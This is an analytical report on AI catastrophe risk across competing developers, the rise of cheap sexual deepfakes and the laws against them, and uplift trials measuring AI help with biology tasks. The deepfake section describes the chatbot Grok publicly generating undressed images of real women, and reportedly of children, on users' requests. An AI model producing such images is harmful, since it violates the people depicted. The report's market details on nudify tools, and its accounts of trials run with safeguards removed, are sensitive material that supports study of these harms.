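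David Krueger, the AI researcher who came up with the example of the careless laboratory, objects to excusing any risk because it is marginal. He counts between three and ten leading developers. If they contribute equally, each is responsible for a tenth to a third of the total risk, and a tenth of an unacceptable chance of human extinction is probably still unacceptable. He also points out that if ten companies each add one percentage point of risk in a month, the total rises by ten points.

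A reader replied with the example of three developers who each pose an independent 80% risk. In the full version, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making that AI safe enough. All three are equally likely to be first. Whoever is first decides the outcome, because a safe AI would prevent later dangerous ones. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 90% of the chance that anyone builds such an AI.

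| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The reader's arithmetic is correct. The third developer adds 2.88 points, while an equal share of the total would be almost 30. Krueger accepted that his estimate had been too simple and noted that it works better for small risks. If each developer instead had a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, the total for three would be 2.97%, and the third would add 0.98 points, or about a third of the total.

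He also noted that developers use similar technology, so their risks are not independent. If their models are all safe or all dangerous, a second or third developer adds even less risk. But more developers also mean more competition, which may lead all of them to take greater risks.

None of this makes the third developer's conduct acceptable, and the reader did not claim that it did. If each of the three developers is responsible only for its own 2.88 points, together they are responsible for 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the risk that would disappear if all three withdrew. The marginal figure is useful to a developer deciding alone, but it leaves out what developers could achieve by agreement. Anthropic's policy also treats the risk from other developers as fixed when it defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Whether those risks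 are unavoidable depends partly on whether anyone tries to get the other developers to stop.

Another reader thought Krueger had missed the real reason people work at these companies, which is that they expect to improve the odds. We can add this to the example by giving the third developer a 50% chance of making its AI safe, instead of 10%. By joining the race, the third developer then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 86.4%, with only the two less careful developers, to about 76%.

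But if the developer then cuts its precautions to match its rivals', the chance of catastrophe goes back up to 89.28%. A company that justifies its existence by being more careful than its competitors loses that justification when it lowers its precautions to their level.

The example assumes that the careful developer is as fast as the others. Suppose its precautions slow it down so much that it comes first only when both rivals fail. The chance of catastrophe is then 88%, slightly higher than if it had stayed out. This is a version of Anthropic's reasonable worry about falling behind. But that worry is a much weaker reason to drop a safeguard that delays the developer by a few days than one that delays it by a year.

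### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers discussed this excuse long before AI companies used it. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone else would otherwise take it. A hired assassin could say the same, so if the excuse works at all, it seems to excuse almost anything.

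Glover also describes a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit had stolen one bowl, he would have harmed one villager. Instead, each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit thinks he has done no harm, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover concludes that harms too small to notice still count, and that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total.

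That is a good answer to a developer who says that it adds too little to the total risk to matter, but a less complete answer to one who says "someone else will". If a bandit stays at home, every villager keeps one bean, unless another bandit takes his place.

Derek Parfit discussed a closer case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither shooter alone makes him worse off, since he would have died anyway, but together they kill him. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. His view is close to how courts treat harms with several sufficient causes, and it would mean that three reckless developers cannot excuse themselves by arguing that the others would have caused the harm anyway.

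Parfit's principle is less helpful to a developer that wants to be careful but is sure other developers won't be. When he discussed joint efforts to help people, such as a rescue that needs several volunteers, he argued that each person's duty to join depends on believing that enough others will. Anthropic's promises to delay are conditional in much the same way.

But the comparison is limited, because the duty not to harm people doesn't usually depend on how others behave. A volunteer can reasonably leave a rescue that is bound to fail, but he still may not join in the shooting. A developer therefore has a better case for declining an expensive safeguard that works only if everyone adopts it than for removing one that still protects somebody.

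Krueger suggested that if the danger is as high as 80%, developers are in a stag hunt. Each hunter would rather help to catch a stag than chase a hare alone, but only if he trusts the others to do their part. Reliable information about what rivals are doing could then be enough to keep developers cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by breaking the agreement even when everyone else keeps it, so somebody has to enforce it. Developers disagree about how dangerous their models are, and those who think the danger is small may expect to gain by breaking an agreement, so it would be unwise to rely on trust alone.

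### A shared limit, published figures and the EU Code

One remedy is to limit the total risk from all developers and give each a share. Suppose governments accepted at most a 1% chance of catastrophe per year from ten companies combined and allotted each company 0.1%. No company could then justify exceeding its share by pointing to a reckless rival. Without separate shares, a company that posed a 0.7% risk would leave only 0.3% for the other nine, which would face tighter limits because of its carelessness.

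Nobody can yet measure such risks accurately enough to tell 0.1% from 0.2%, so a regulator would probably have to require particular safeguards or a convincing argument for safety, and apply the same standard to every company. Anthropic says its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments were good enough. It also wants countries to harmonize their standards. A limit that covered only some countries would leave the original problem unsolved in the others.

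Publishing both the absolute and the marginal risk is much easier, and a company can start without waiting for its rivals. Readers could then see when a developer was adding a small risk to a very dangerous total. But Williams and Freund doubt that reporting an unacceptable risk while defending a release would get the same reaction as a pause. Anthropic also mostly assesses itself. Its policy requires outside review only when a highly capable model is involved and the public report omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it.

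Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign it promise to protect their models against theft, except models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This exception makes sense because few people would steal a model when they could get a better one free. However, a model that is weaker overall could still be stronger at one dangerous task. Williams and colleagues think it is unclear whether a company could similarly use a competitor's model to justify weaker safeguards against misuse.

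The Code also reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. OpenAI, for example, says it does not have to update its regular risk report on such a model. But the developer must have good reason to think the reference model's risks are acceptable, so a reckless competitor's model should not qualify.

In the same document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It makes no exception there for cases where a rival has weaker safeguards. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, it would still have to explain why the remaining risk from a model covered by the *Frontier Governance Framework* was acceptable. But OpenAI itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, and it lists "insights from other deployed models" among the evidence it may use.

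## What changed when sexual deepfakes became cheap to make?

Fake sexual images are a good test of how to count a fall in cost, because the harm is old, the cost fell sharply in a few years, and researchers recorded prices, tools and victims as it fell. Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that open models had added considerable risk of this harm, but most of the measurements came later.

### From an evening's work to fifteen seconds

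Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* that people faked nude pictures in darkrooms, and later with Photoshop, long before they had AI. One good picture of the victim's face was enough, but the forger needed the skill to blend it convincingly onto another body.

From about 2017, hobbyists used machine learning to put people's faces into pornographic videos. The best-known market for these videos was the website MrDeepFakes. For *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the site's public pages in late 2023. They found about 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, uploaded by only 1,880 users and viewed more than 1.5 billion times. Anyone who wanted a video had to collect enough pictures of the victim's face, learn the software and have a powerful computer, or pay someone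 else to make it. In the 58 posts that gave a price, a video cost $87.50 on average, though most requests named no price.

The next method needed fewer pictures. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied customized versions of downloadable image generators, most of them small add-on files that let the generator reproduce one person's likeness. Someone could make one with as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. By December 2024, users of Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had uploaded more than 34,000 models tagged "Celebrity" and downloaded them 14.9 million times. Of about 2,100 deepfake models that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. Counts of models and downloads don't measure how many fakes people made or how many of those were sexual.

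"Nudify" services removed most of the remaining work. The user uploads one photograph of a clothed person, and the site returns a fake nude. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 such sites in July 2024, 19 of which specialized in undressing women. On the cheapest paid plans, an image cost 31 cents on average, and as little as 6 cents. Some sites delivered it in barely 15 seconds, according to *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025). For ethical reasons the researchers uploaded no photographs, so they recorded what the sites advertised and could not check the quality of the results.

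| Method | Pictures of the victim | What else the forger needs | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual photo editing | One | Skill and perhaps an evening | The forger's own time |
| Face-swap video, 2023 | A large collection | Software skills and a powerful computer | $87.50 on average to commission |
| Custom image model, 2024 | About 20 | A good graphics card and a tutorial | Little beyond the hardware |
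| Nudify site, 2024 | One | A web browser | 31 cents an image on average |
| Nudify site, 2026 | One | A web browser | First few images often free, then 10 to 50 cents each |

The 2026 prices come from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). The free images matter for casual users because the sites usually sell credits in bundles that start at about $10. Köver notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026) that users need only an email address to get the free images.

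The drop from $87.50 to 31 cents is about 280-fold, but it compares a video with a still picture. One of the 20 sites Gibson and colleagues examined allows a fairer comparison. It charged $20 for a human "expert" to undress the person in a photograph using AI tools, about 65 times the average price on the automated sites. Either figure far exceeds the tenfold drop Bankston and Soltani proposed as a test for police surveillance. Video is also becoming easier to make. According to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video*, more and more of these services can turn a single photograph into a short explicit clip.

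### How much more of it is there?

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 websites that would make sexual images from a photograph of a real person. Together they had about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. In 2023 the research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 providers in one month. These figures do not show that use grew by two-thirds, because the later count covered five times as many sites, including general photo editors that many people use innocently. Someone who visited several sites may also have been counted more than once.

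A smaller count is better evidence of a trend. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports that ten leading nudify sites received over 10 million visits in October 2025, only 4% more than six months earlier. By then, sexual deepfakes had been cheap to make for over a year, so much of the growth may have come earlier.

The chatbot Grok then made sexual deepfakes even easier to make and share. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs and asking Grok to undress the women, and Grok posted the results publicly. Users no longer had to find a nudify site, save the photograph or send the fake to anyone.

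*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok generated 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made the estimate by classifying a sample of 20,000 images and scaling up the result. It counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized and did not look at users' instructions. The estimate therefore shows how fast Grok produced such images, but not how many depicted real people without their consent.

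The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found over 428,000 posts between November 2025 and April 1, 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance, most of them from the end of December to January 11. Grok's developer restricted image generation to paying users on January 9 and added safeguards against undressing on January 14. Requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, and Grok appeared to have stopped complying. Requests peaked at the same time as news coverage, so fading interest, rather than the safeguards, may explain some of the decline.

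Surveys of young people give very different figures, partly because the questions differ. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*, 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 told the charity Thorn that someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude. beSpacific's *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* cites a Save the Children survey in Spain in which one in five young people said this had happened to them as minors. Hawkins and colleagues cite an American survey in which 15% of high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. That figure is a poor guide to the number of victims, since a whole school may hear about one case. Victims may also never find out. To show a rise, researchers would have to ask the same question year after year.

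The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States received over 30,000 reports in 2025 of people trying to generate such material. Both figures depend on how hard people look, since British analysts search for the material themselves and American reports can rise because a company installs a better filter. But better searching alone probably doesn't explain such a large rise in videos, especially since video generators improved so much in the same period.

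### From film stars to classmates

The strongest evidence that the victims have changed comes from 4chan, an anonymous forum. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos from one of its boards between January 27 and March 8, 2026. Of these, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies.

That comparison exaggerates the change, because MrDeepFakes, the main site in the earlier research, officially allowed only fakes of celebrities. On the 4chan board, people post a photograph of anyone and ask others to make a fake nude of that person. Even on MrDeepFakes, Han and colleagues found that 14% of the people they checked fell far below the site's threshold for fame.

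Results also differ within 4chan. In another 4chan community in 2025, Medeiros and colleagues identified 6,098 requests for fakes of celebrities and only 190 for fakes of private people. But they analyzed only text, so they would have missed a classmate's photograph posted with just the word "nudify".

Another comparison by Cui and colleagues is smaller but more convincing, because it comes from one board at one time. Private people appeared in 60% of the videos and 53% of the images. Making a video usually takes one photograph, while many of the images came from custom models that need about 20. A classmate may have only a few pictures online, whereas celebrities have thousands. The difference fits the idea that private people become more likely targets when fewer photographs are needed.

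Schoolchildren can now make sexual deepfakes, and a new group of people being able to commit a harm is one sign of a difference in kind. Medeiros and colleagues report that incidents of students using nudify tools on classmates have come to light at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023. The count includes only cases that schools reported, so the true number is probably higher. Before these tools, a few teenagers could use Photoshop well, but hardly any could produce a convincing fake nude of a classmate in a minute.

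The victims have changed too, though less completely. A skilled forger with a grudge could always target a private person, but most people don't know a skilled forger. Now anyone with a grudge can make a fake of anyone who has a photograph online.

There is less evidence that the number of fakes has overwhelmed existing defences, or that people who haven't been targeted have lost trust. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign that three forums were removing fakes, but the people running them may not have wanted to. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue mentions research suggesting that fear of deepfakes discourages women from taking part in public life, but this does not show that cheap tools caused the fear.

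Cheap tools mostly expose film stars to more of a harm they already faced. The harm is different in kind for a 14-year-old whose classmate makes a fake nude from her photo at lunchtime, because ten years ago neither of them would have been in that position.

### Can guilty people now deny real evidence?

Deepfakes that are cheap to make might also harm people who never appear in one. In 2019 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described a "liar's dividend," in which a guilty person can dismiss a real video as fake once the public knows that anyone can fake one.

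Some experiments support part of the idea. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that warning people about deepfakes before showing them political videos made them more likely to disbelieve real videos and no better at recognizing fakes. *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) found that a deepfake of Barack Obama left more British adults uncertain than deceived, and that this uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media.

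In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians keep support by falsely calling a real scandal misinformation. Across five experiments, more than 15,000 Americans learned about a real scandal and then read a response from the politician. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologized or said nothing. This worked mainly when participants had read about the scandal, and largely failed when they had seen it on video.

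This is evidence against the claim that easily made deepfakes have made video useless as proof. Denial worked against written reports, but those were always easy to deny, so deepfakes need not be the reason. But the experiments took place before people could make a convincing clip from one photograph, so the result for video may not last. The participants were also judging politicians, not deciding whether a recording was real, as jurors might.

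Claiming that real sexual images are fake could help either the person who posted them or the person they show. A man who posts real pictures of a former partner can say that AI made them, but this would not help him much under a law that covers both real and fake images. A woman whose real pictures have leaked can also say they are fake, and more people may now believe her.

### Laws about images and laws about tools

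The main American law, the Take It Down Act, deals with what happens after someone makes an image. Signed on May 19, 2025, the law criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or synthetic, according to Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. A second part, which took effect a year later, requires platforms to remove such an image and identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, as Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* explains. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this part, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*.

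Removal only helps victims who know about the image. Cui and colleagues found that fakes of private people rarely spread beyond the original 4chan thread, so many victims will never find them and request removal. The FTC has also tried to use the law against toolmakers by sending warning letters to 12 nudify sites, according to Digital Watch's *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance*. But a site that gives a fake privately to one customer may have nothing public to remove.

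Britain has gone further by making it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Its Crime and Policing Act 2026 deals with AI tools made to generate child sexual abuse images. In January 2026, during the Grok episode, the government also promised to use that legislation to ban the supply of nudify tools.

The European Union has regulated the tools most directly. Since December 2, 2026, its AI Act has prohibited supplying or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). Providers can still sell general image generators with adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection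 (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

| Law | What it regulates | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, criminal part | Publishing an image | In force since May 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act, removal duty | Leaving an image up after a valid request | In force since May 2026 |
| UK Online Safety Act 2023 | Sharing an image | In force since January 2024 |
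| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Creating or requesting an image | In force since February 2026 |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Tools for making child sexual abuse images | Passed in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, new prohibition | Supplying or using tools that make the images | In force since December 2, 2026 |

These laws affect different factors in the total harm. Removing an image quickly reduces the damage it does. Punishing people who create or share images should reduce the number who try, as long as they know the law and expect to be caught, which is doubtful for a 14-year-old acting on impulse. Rules about tools are meant to reverse the drop in effort needed to make a deepfake, by making the tools harder to find and use.

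Companies and local officials can do this too. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024 and has since brought the total to 22 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but the same searches no longer found them in June. Payments are harder to block. Some sites display familiar card logos but send the payment through a cryptocurrency service, so a bank is less likely to notice what the customer is buying.

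### Free speech and overbroad rules

Critics of the Take It Down Act worry most about false removal requests. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a brief statement of good faith. The Act has no procedure for the person who posted the image to object, and it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. With 48 hours to decide and a large fine for leaving an unlawful image up, a platform's safest choice is to delete any image that is reported. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he planned to use the law for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. Indicator's *The real problem with the Take It Down Act* predicts that people will abuse the law but supports it because doing nothing would leave the worst services alone.

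Sexual deepfakes also raise a constitutional question. American courts have mostly upheld state laws against sharing real intimate pictures, according to *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026). Those laws were designed for private pictures shared in breach of confidence. A deepfake is usually made from a photograph that the victim posted publicly, so confidentiality is a weak argument for restricting it.

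Defamation law does not cover every sexual deepfake, because one that is clearly labelled as fake makes no false claim about anyone. Yet research cited by Han and colleagues suggests that victims suffer whether or not the fake looks real. The better argument for laws against sexual deepfakes is probably that people should control sexual depictions of themselves. That argument does not depend on secrecy or deception, but courts have less experience with it.

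Tool bans can also be too broad because software that lets shoppers see themselves in a new coat can be used to make images of strangers in lingerie. The EU's exception for systems with adequate safeguards addresses much of this problem for companies that run their models on their own servers, but it works less well for downloadable models, whose safeguards users can remove. Cui and colleagues attributed 66.5% of the videos in their collection to Wan, a downloadable model. Requiring safeguards that nobody can remove may prevent developers from publishing open image and video models in Europe, but without that requirement the ban will miss the tools that the most committed forgers use.

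### Did closing a major service help?

MrDeepFakes shut down in May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently cut it off. A week earlier, the House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied how the two events together affected 4chan and two other forums that host sexual deepfakes. For each forum, they predicted how much deepfake activity there would have been without the two events, using a mix of other pornographic sections whose activity had previously followed the same pattern as the deepfake section.

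Activity on all three forums stayed at or above the predicted level until the study ended in September 2025. The researchers conclude that the closure and the new law moved the activity elsewhere without suppressing it.

The study shows that these forums did not shrink, but it is weaker evidence that all of the activity moved. On one forum, the increase began before either event. AI video tools were also improving that year, which would have increased deepfake posts but not posts about other kinds of pornography, so growth caused by better tools could look like migration. The study also did not compare the growth on the three forums with the activity lost from MrDeepFakes. If MrDeepFakes lost 100 posts a week and the other forums gained 40, total activity would have fallen even if some of it had moved.

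Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions on 4chan of such models and other tools rose briefly that July and August, so the ban may have moved some activity there. But their data begin in June, so they could not compare the rise with activity before the ban.

Deleted models are often still available. Cui and colleagues found that nearly all the explicit models shared on the 4chan board they studied came from one public archive. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the models in it at least once, but people could still download them.

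All of this evidence is about people committed enough to join a forum, follow tutorials and look for a new site when the old one closes. They are like the OxyContin users who switched to heroin. A boy who tries a free app because a friend mentioned it may not look for another if it disappears. The fall in requests to Grok is consistent with this, although nobody has shown how many of those users went to nudify sites instead.

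Researchers could use the EU ban to find out, by comparing visits to nudify sites from EU countries with visits from countries without a ban, before and after December 2. They would have to allow for people who use software to hide their location, though casual users are probably less likely to do that. Asking pupils in both groups of countries the same questions every year would also help, because web traffic can't show whether fewer children are finding fake nudes of themselves.

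## What have experiments shown about AI help with biological weapons?

Biological attacks are too rare for researchers to study by counting cases, as they can with deepfake websites, images and victims. Instead, researchers run experiments called uplift trials. They give some people an AI model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well each group does at a safe task that resembles part of the dangerous one.

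### How an uplift trial works

Researchers assign participants to the groups at random. If volunteers could choose, the most confident ones might all pick the AI group, and it would be hard to tell how much the model had helped them.

In practice, a trial's baseline is the set of tools its control group may use, even if a developer's policy names a different baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore advises researchers to drop the phrase "human uplift study" and state which AI system they tested, on which outcome, for which people, and compared with what.

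Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so researchers use proxy tasks, such as writing a plan, answering exam questions or working with harmless organisms. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on features such as the expertise they need, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. Their minimum standard is unclear. In the main text, predictions must explain over 25% of the variation, but in the appendix a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which explains only about 6%. Researchers can run this check only on tasks that are safe to test, so they always have to infer how well the results apply to building a real weapon.

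Researchers also have to choose which outcome to measure. Completing the whole task is closest to what an attacker needs, but researchers learn little if hardly anyone completes it. Partial progress and graders' scores give more data but are further from the real danger. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes a two-day planning trial that grades each part of a plan. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The trial compares people who use the model from the start with people who plan without it. It also gives one group the model on the second day, to measure how much they improve the plans they wrote without it on the first. That improvement will probably overstate the model's effect unless researchers subtract the improvement people would have made anyway with another day's work.

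A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. By a standard calculation, 95% power requires about 76 people in each group if success rises from 5% to 25%, and about 715 if it rises from 5% to only 10%.

A trial that finds no significant difference does not show that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend using an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit chosen in advance. They also recommend a third condition in which the AI does the task alone, because a person who only copies out a model's answer has contributed little.

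### The early studies

The first well-known trials, both published in 2024, tested written work. RAND asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, and OpenAI gave research tasks to 100 people. According to Vaccaro and colleagues' review, participants with AI scored 6% lower than those without it in RAND's study and 15% higher in OpenAI's, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND had only four to six teams per condition, so it could have detected only a very large effect, and the models in both studies are now long out of date.

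Researchers have since run longer planning trials with the models' safeguards removed, computer-based trials with several models at once, and trials in real laboratories. The early laboratory trials were very small. Anthropic ran one in 2024 with eight people and basic procedures. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the trial found no sign of uplift, but that everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet.

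### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial so far. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants in both groups worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

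The control group could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific papers. The researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, and did not allow posting on forums or messaging people for advice. The baseline was therefore the internet of 2025 without AI, which differs from both OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Anthropic's 2023 one. Four people in the control group admitted using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

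The models ran without the safety filters that normally block help with dangerous biology, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than what a member of the public could have got from them.

The five tasks represented stages in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials and were not directly connected. Three were "core" tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

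| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Completed the cell task, among people who stayed to the end | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Estimated success on a typical task of this kind | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

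P is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large in AI's favour if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if P is below 0.05.

Only nine people completed the core tasks, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main outcome. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none showed a significant difference across all participants. The AI group also completed the cell task about six days sooner.

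To get more out of the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which gave the estimate of 1.42. They decided to do this after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate deserves less weight than one from an analysis planned in advance.

They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of the steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. If more people with AI start a task, they will probably be ahead at every later step too. The researchers' analysis of each task as a whole is more informative. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

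### What the trial rules out

The trial is good evidence against a fivefold uplift for novices using the models of mid-2025, since both 95% intervals have an upper limit of 2.62. But it can't rule out a doubling, which might matter a great deal. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the true rates were much lower, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

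The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 715 people in each group would cost about $18 million.

Five people in the control group completed the core tasks without AI, so the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose is finite here, and a model that helped novices would increase an ability that some of them already had. This doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon with the internet alone, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the stages into one project, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. In other respects, a real offender would have it easier, because he could study in the evenings and ask people for advice.

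The models also made mistakes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, examined conversations and lab notebooks from the DNA task. Part of this task was choosing the right materials, a puzzle that people could solve at a computer before starting work at the bench. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed for lack of practical skill.

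But many of the 56 had ordered extra materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

If a better model had guided all 60 people who ordered materials to the right choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. The real number would probably be lower, since those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, the calculation shows how much the trial's result could depend on errors that newer models don't make.

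No laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work in November. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists what a repeat would find. The median prediction was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Their predictions for the original trial had been far too high, at 27% with AI and 12% without. Now that they have seen its result, their new predictions may be too low.

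### Larger effects on paper and on screen

Anthropic ran a trial that helped it decide how to release Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The group with Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the control group, and its plans contained far fewer critical errors.

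With groups this small, chance can change the result a lot. Vaccaro and colleagues list two of Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on the same kind of planning task. The ratios were 2.1, which was statistically significant, and 1.5, which was not. Anthropic has also reported a ratio of 1.97 for the later Opus 4.5 in an exercise on reconstructing a virus.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology questions and computer tasks. Some tasks took up to 13 hours. After statistical adjustment, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. This is a large effect, an increase of about 3.4-fold. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, as does *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, but 4.16 is the ratio of the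 two groups' odds of being right. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

| Trial | What people did | Participants | Result with AI ÷ result without |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Planned an attack | 15 teams | 0.94 (not significant) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research tasks | 100 | 1.15 (not significant) |
| Anthropic, Opus 4, 2025 | Wrote an acquisition plan | 8–10 per group | 2.5 (significant) |
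| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Questions and computer tasks | 57 | About 3.4 (significant) |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Three core laboratory tasks | 153 | 0.79 (not significant) |

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The comparison favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

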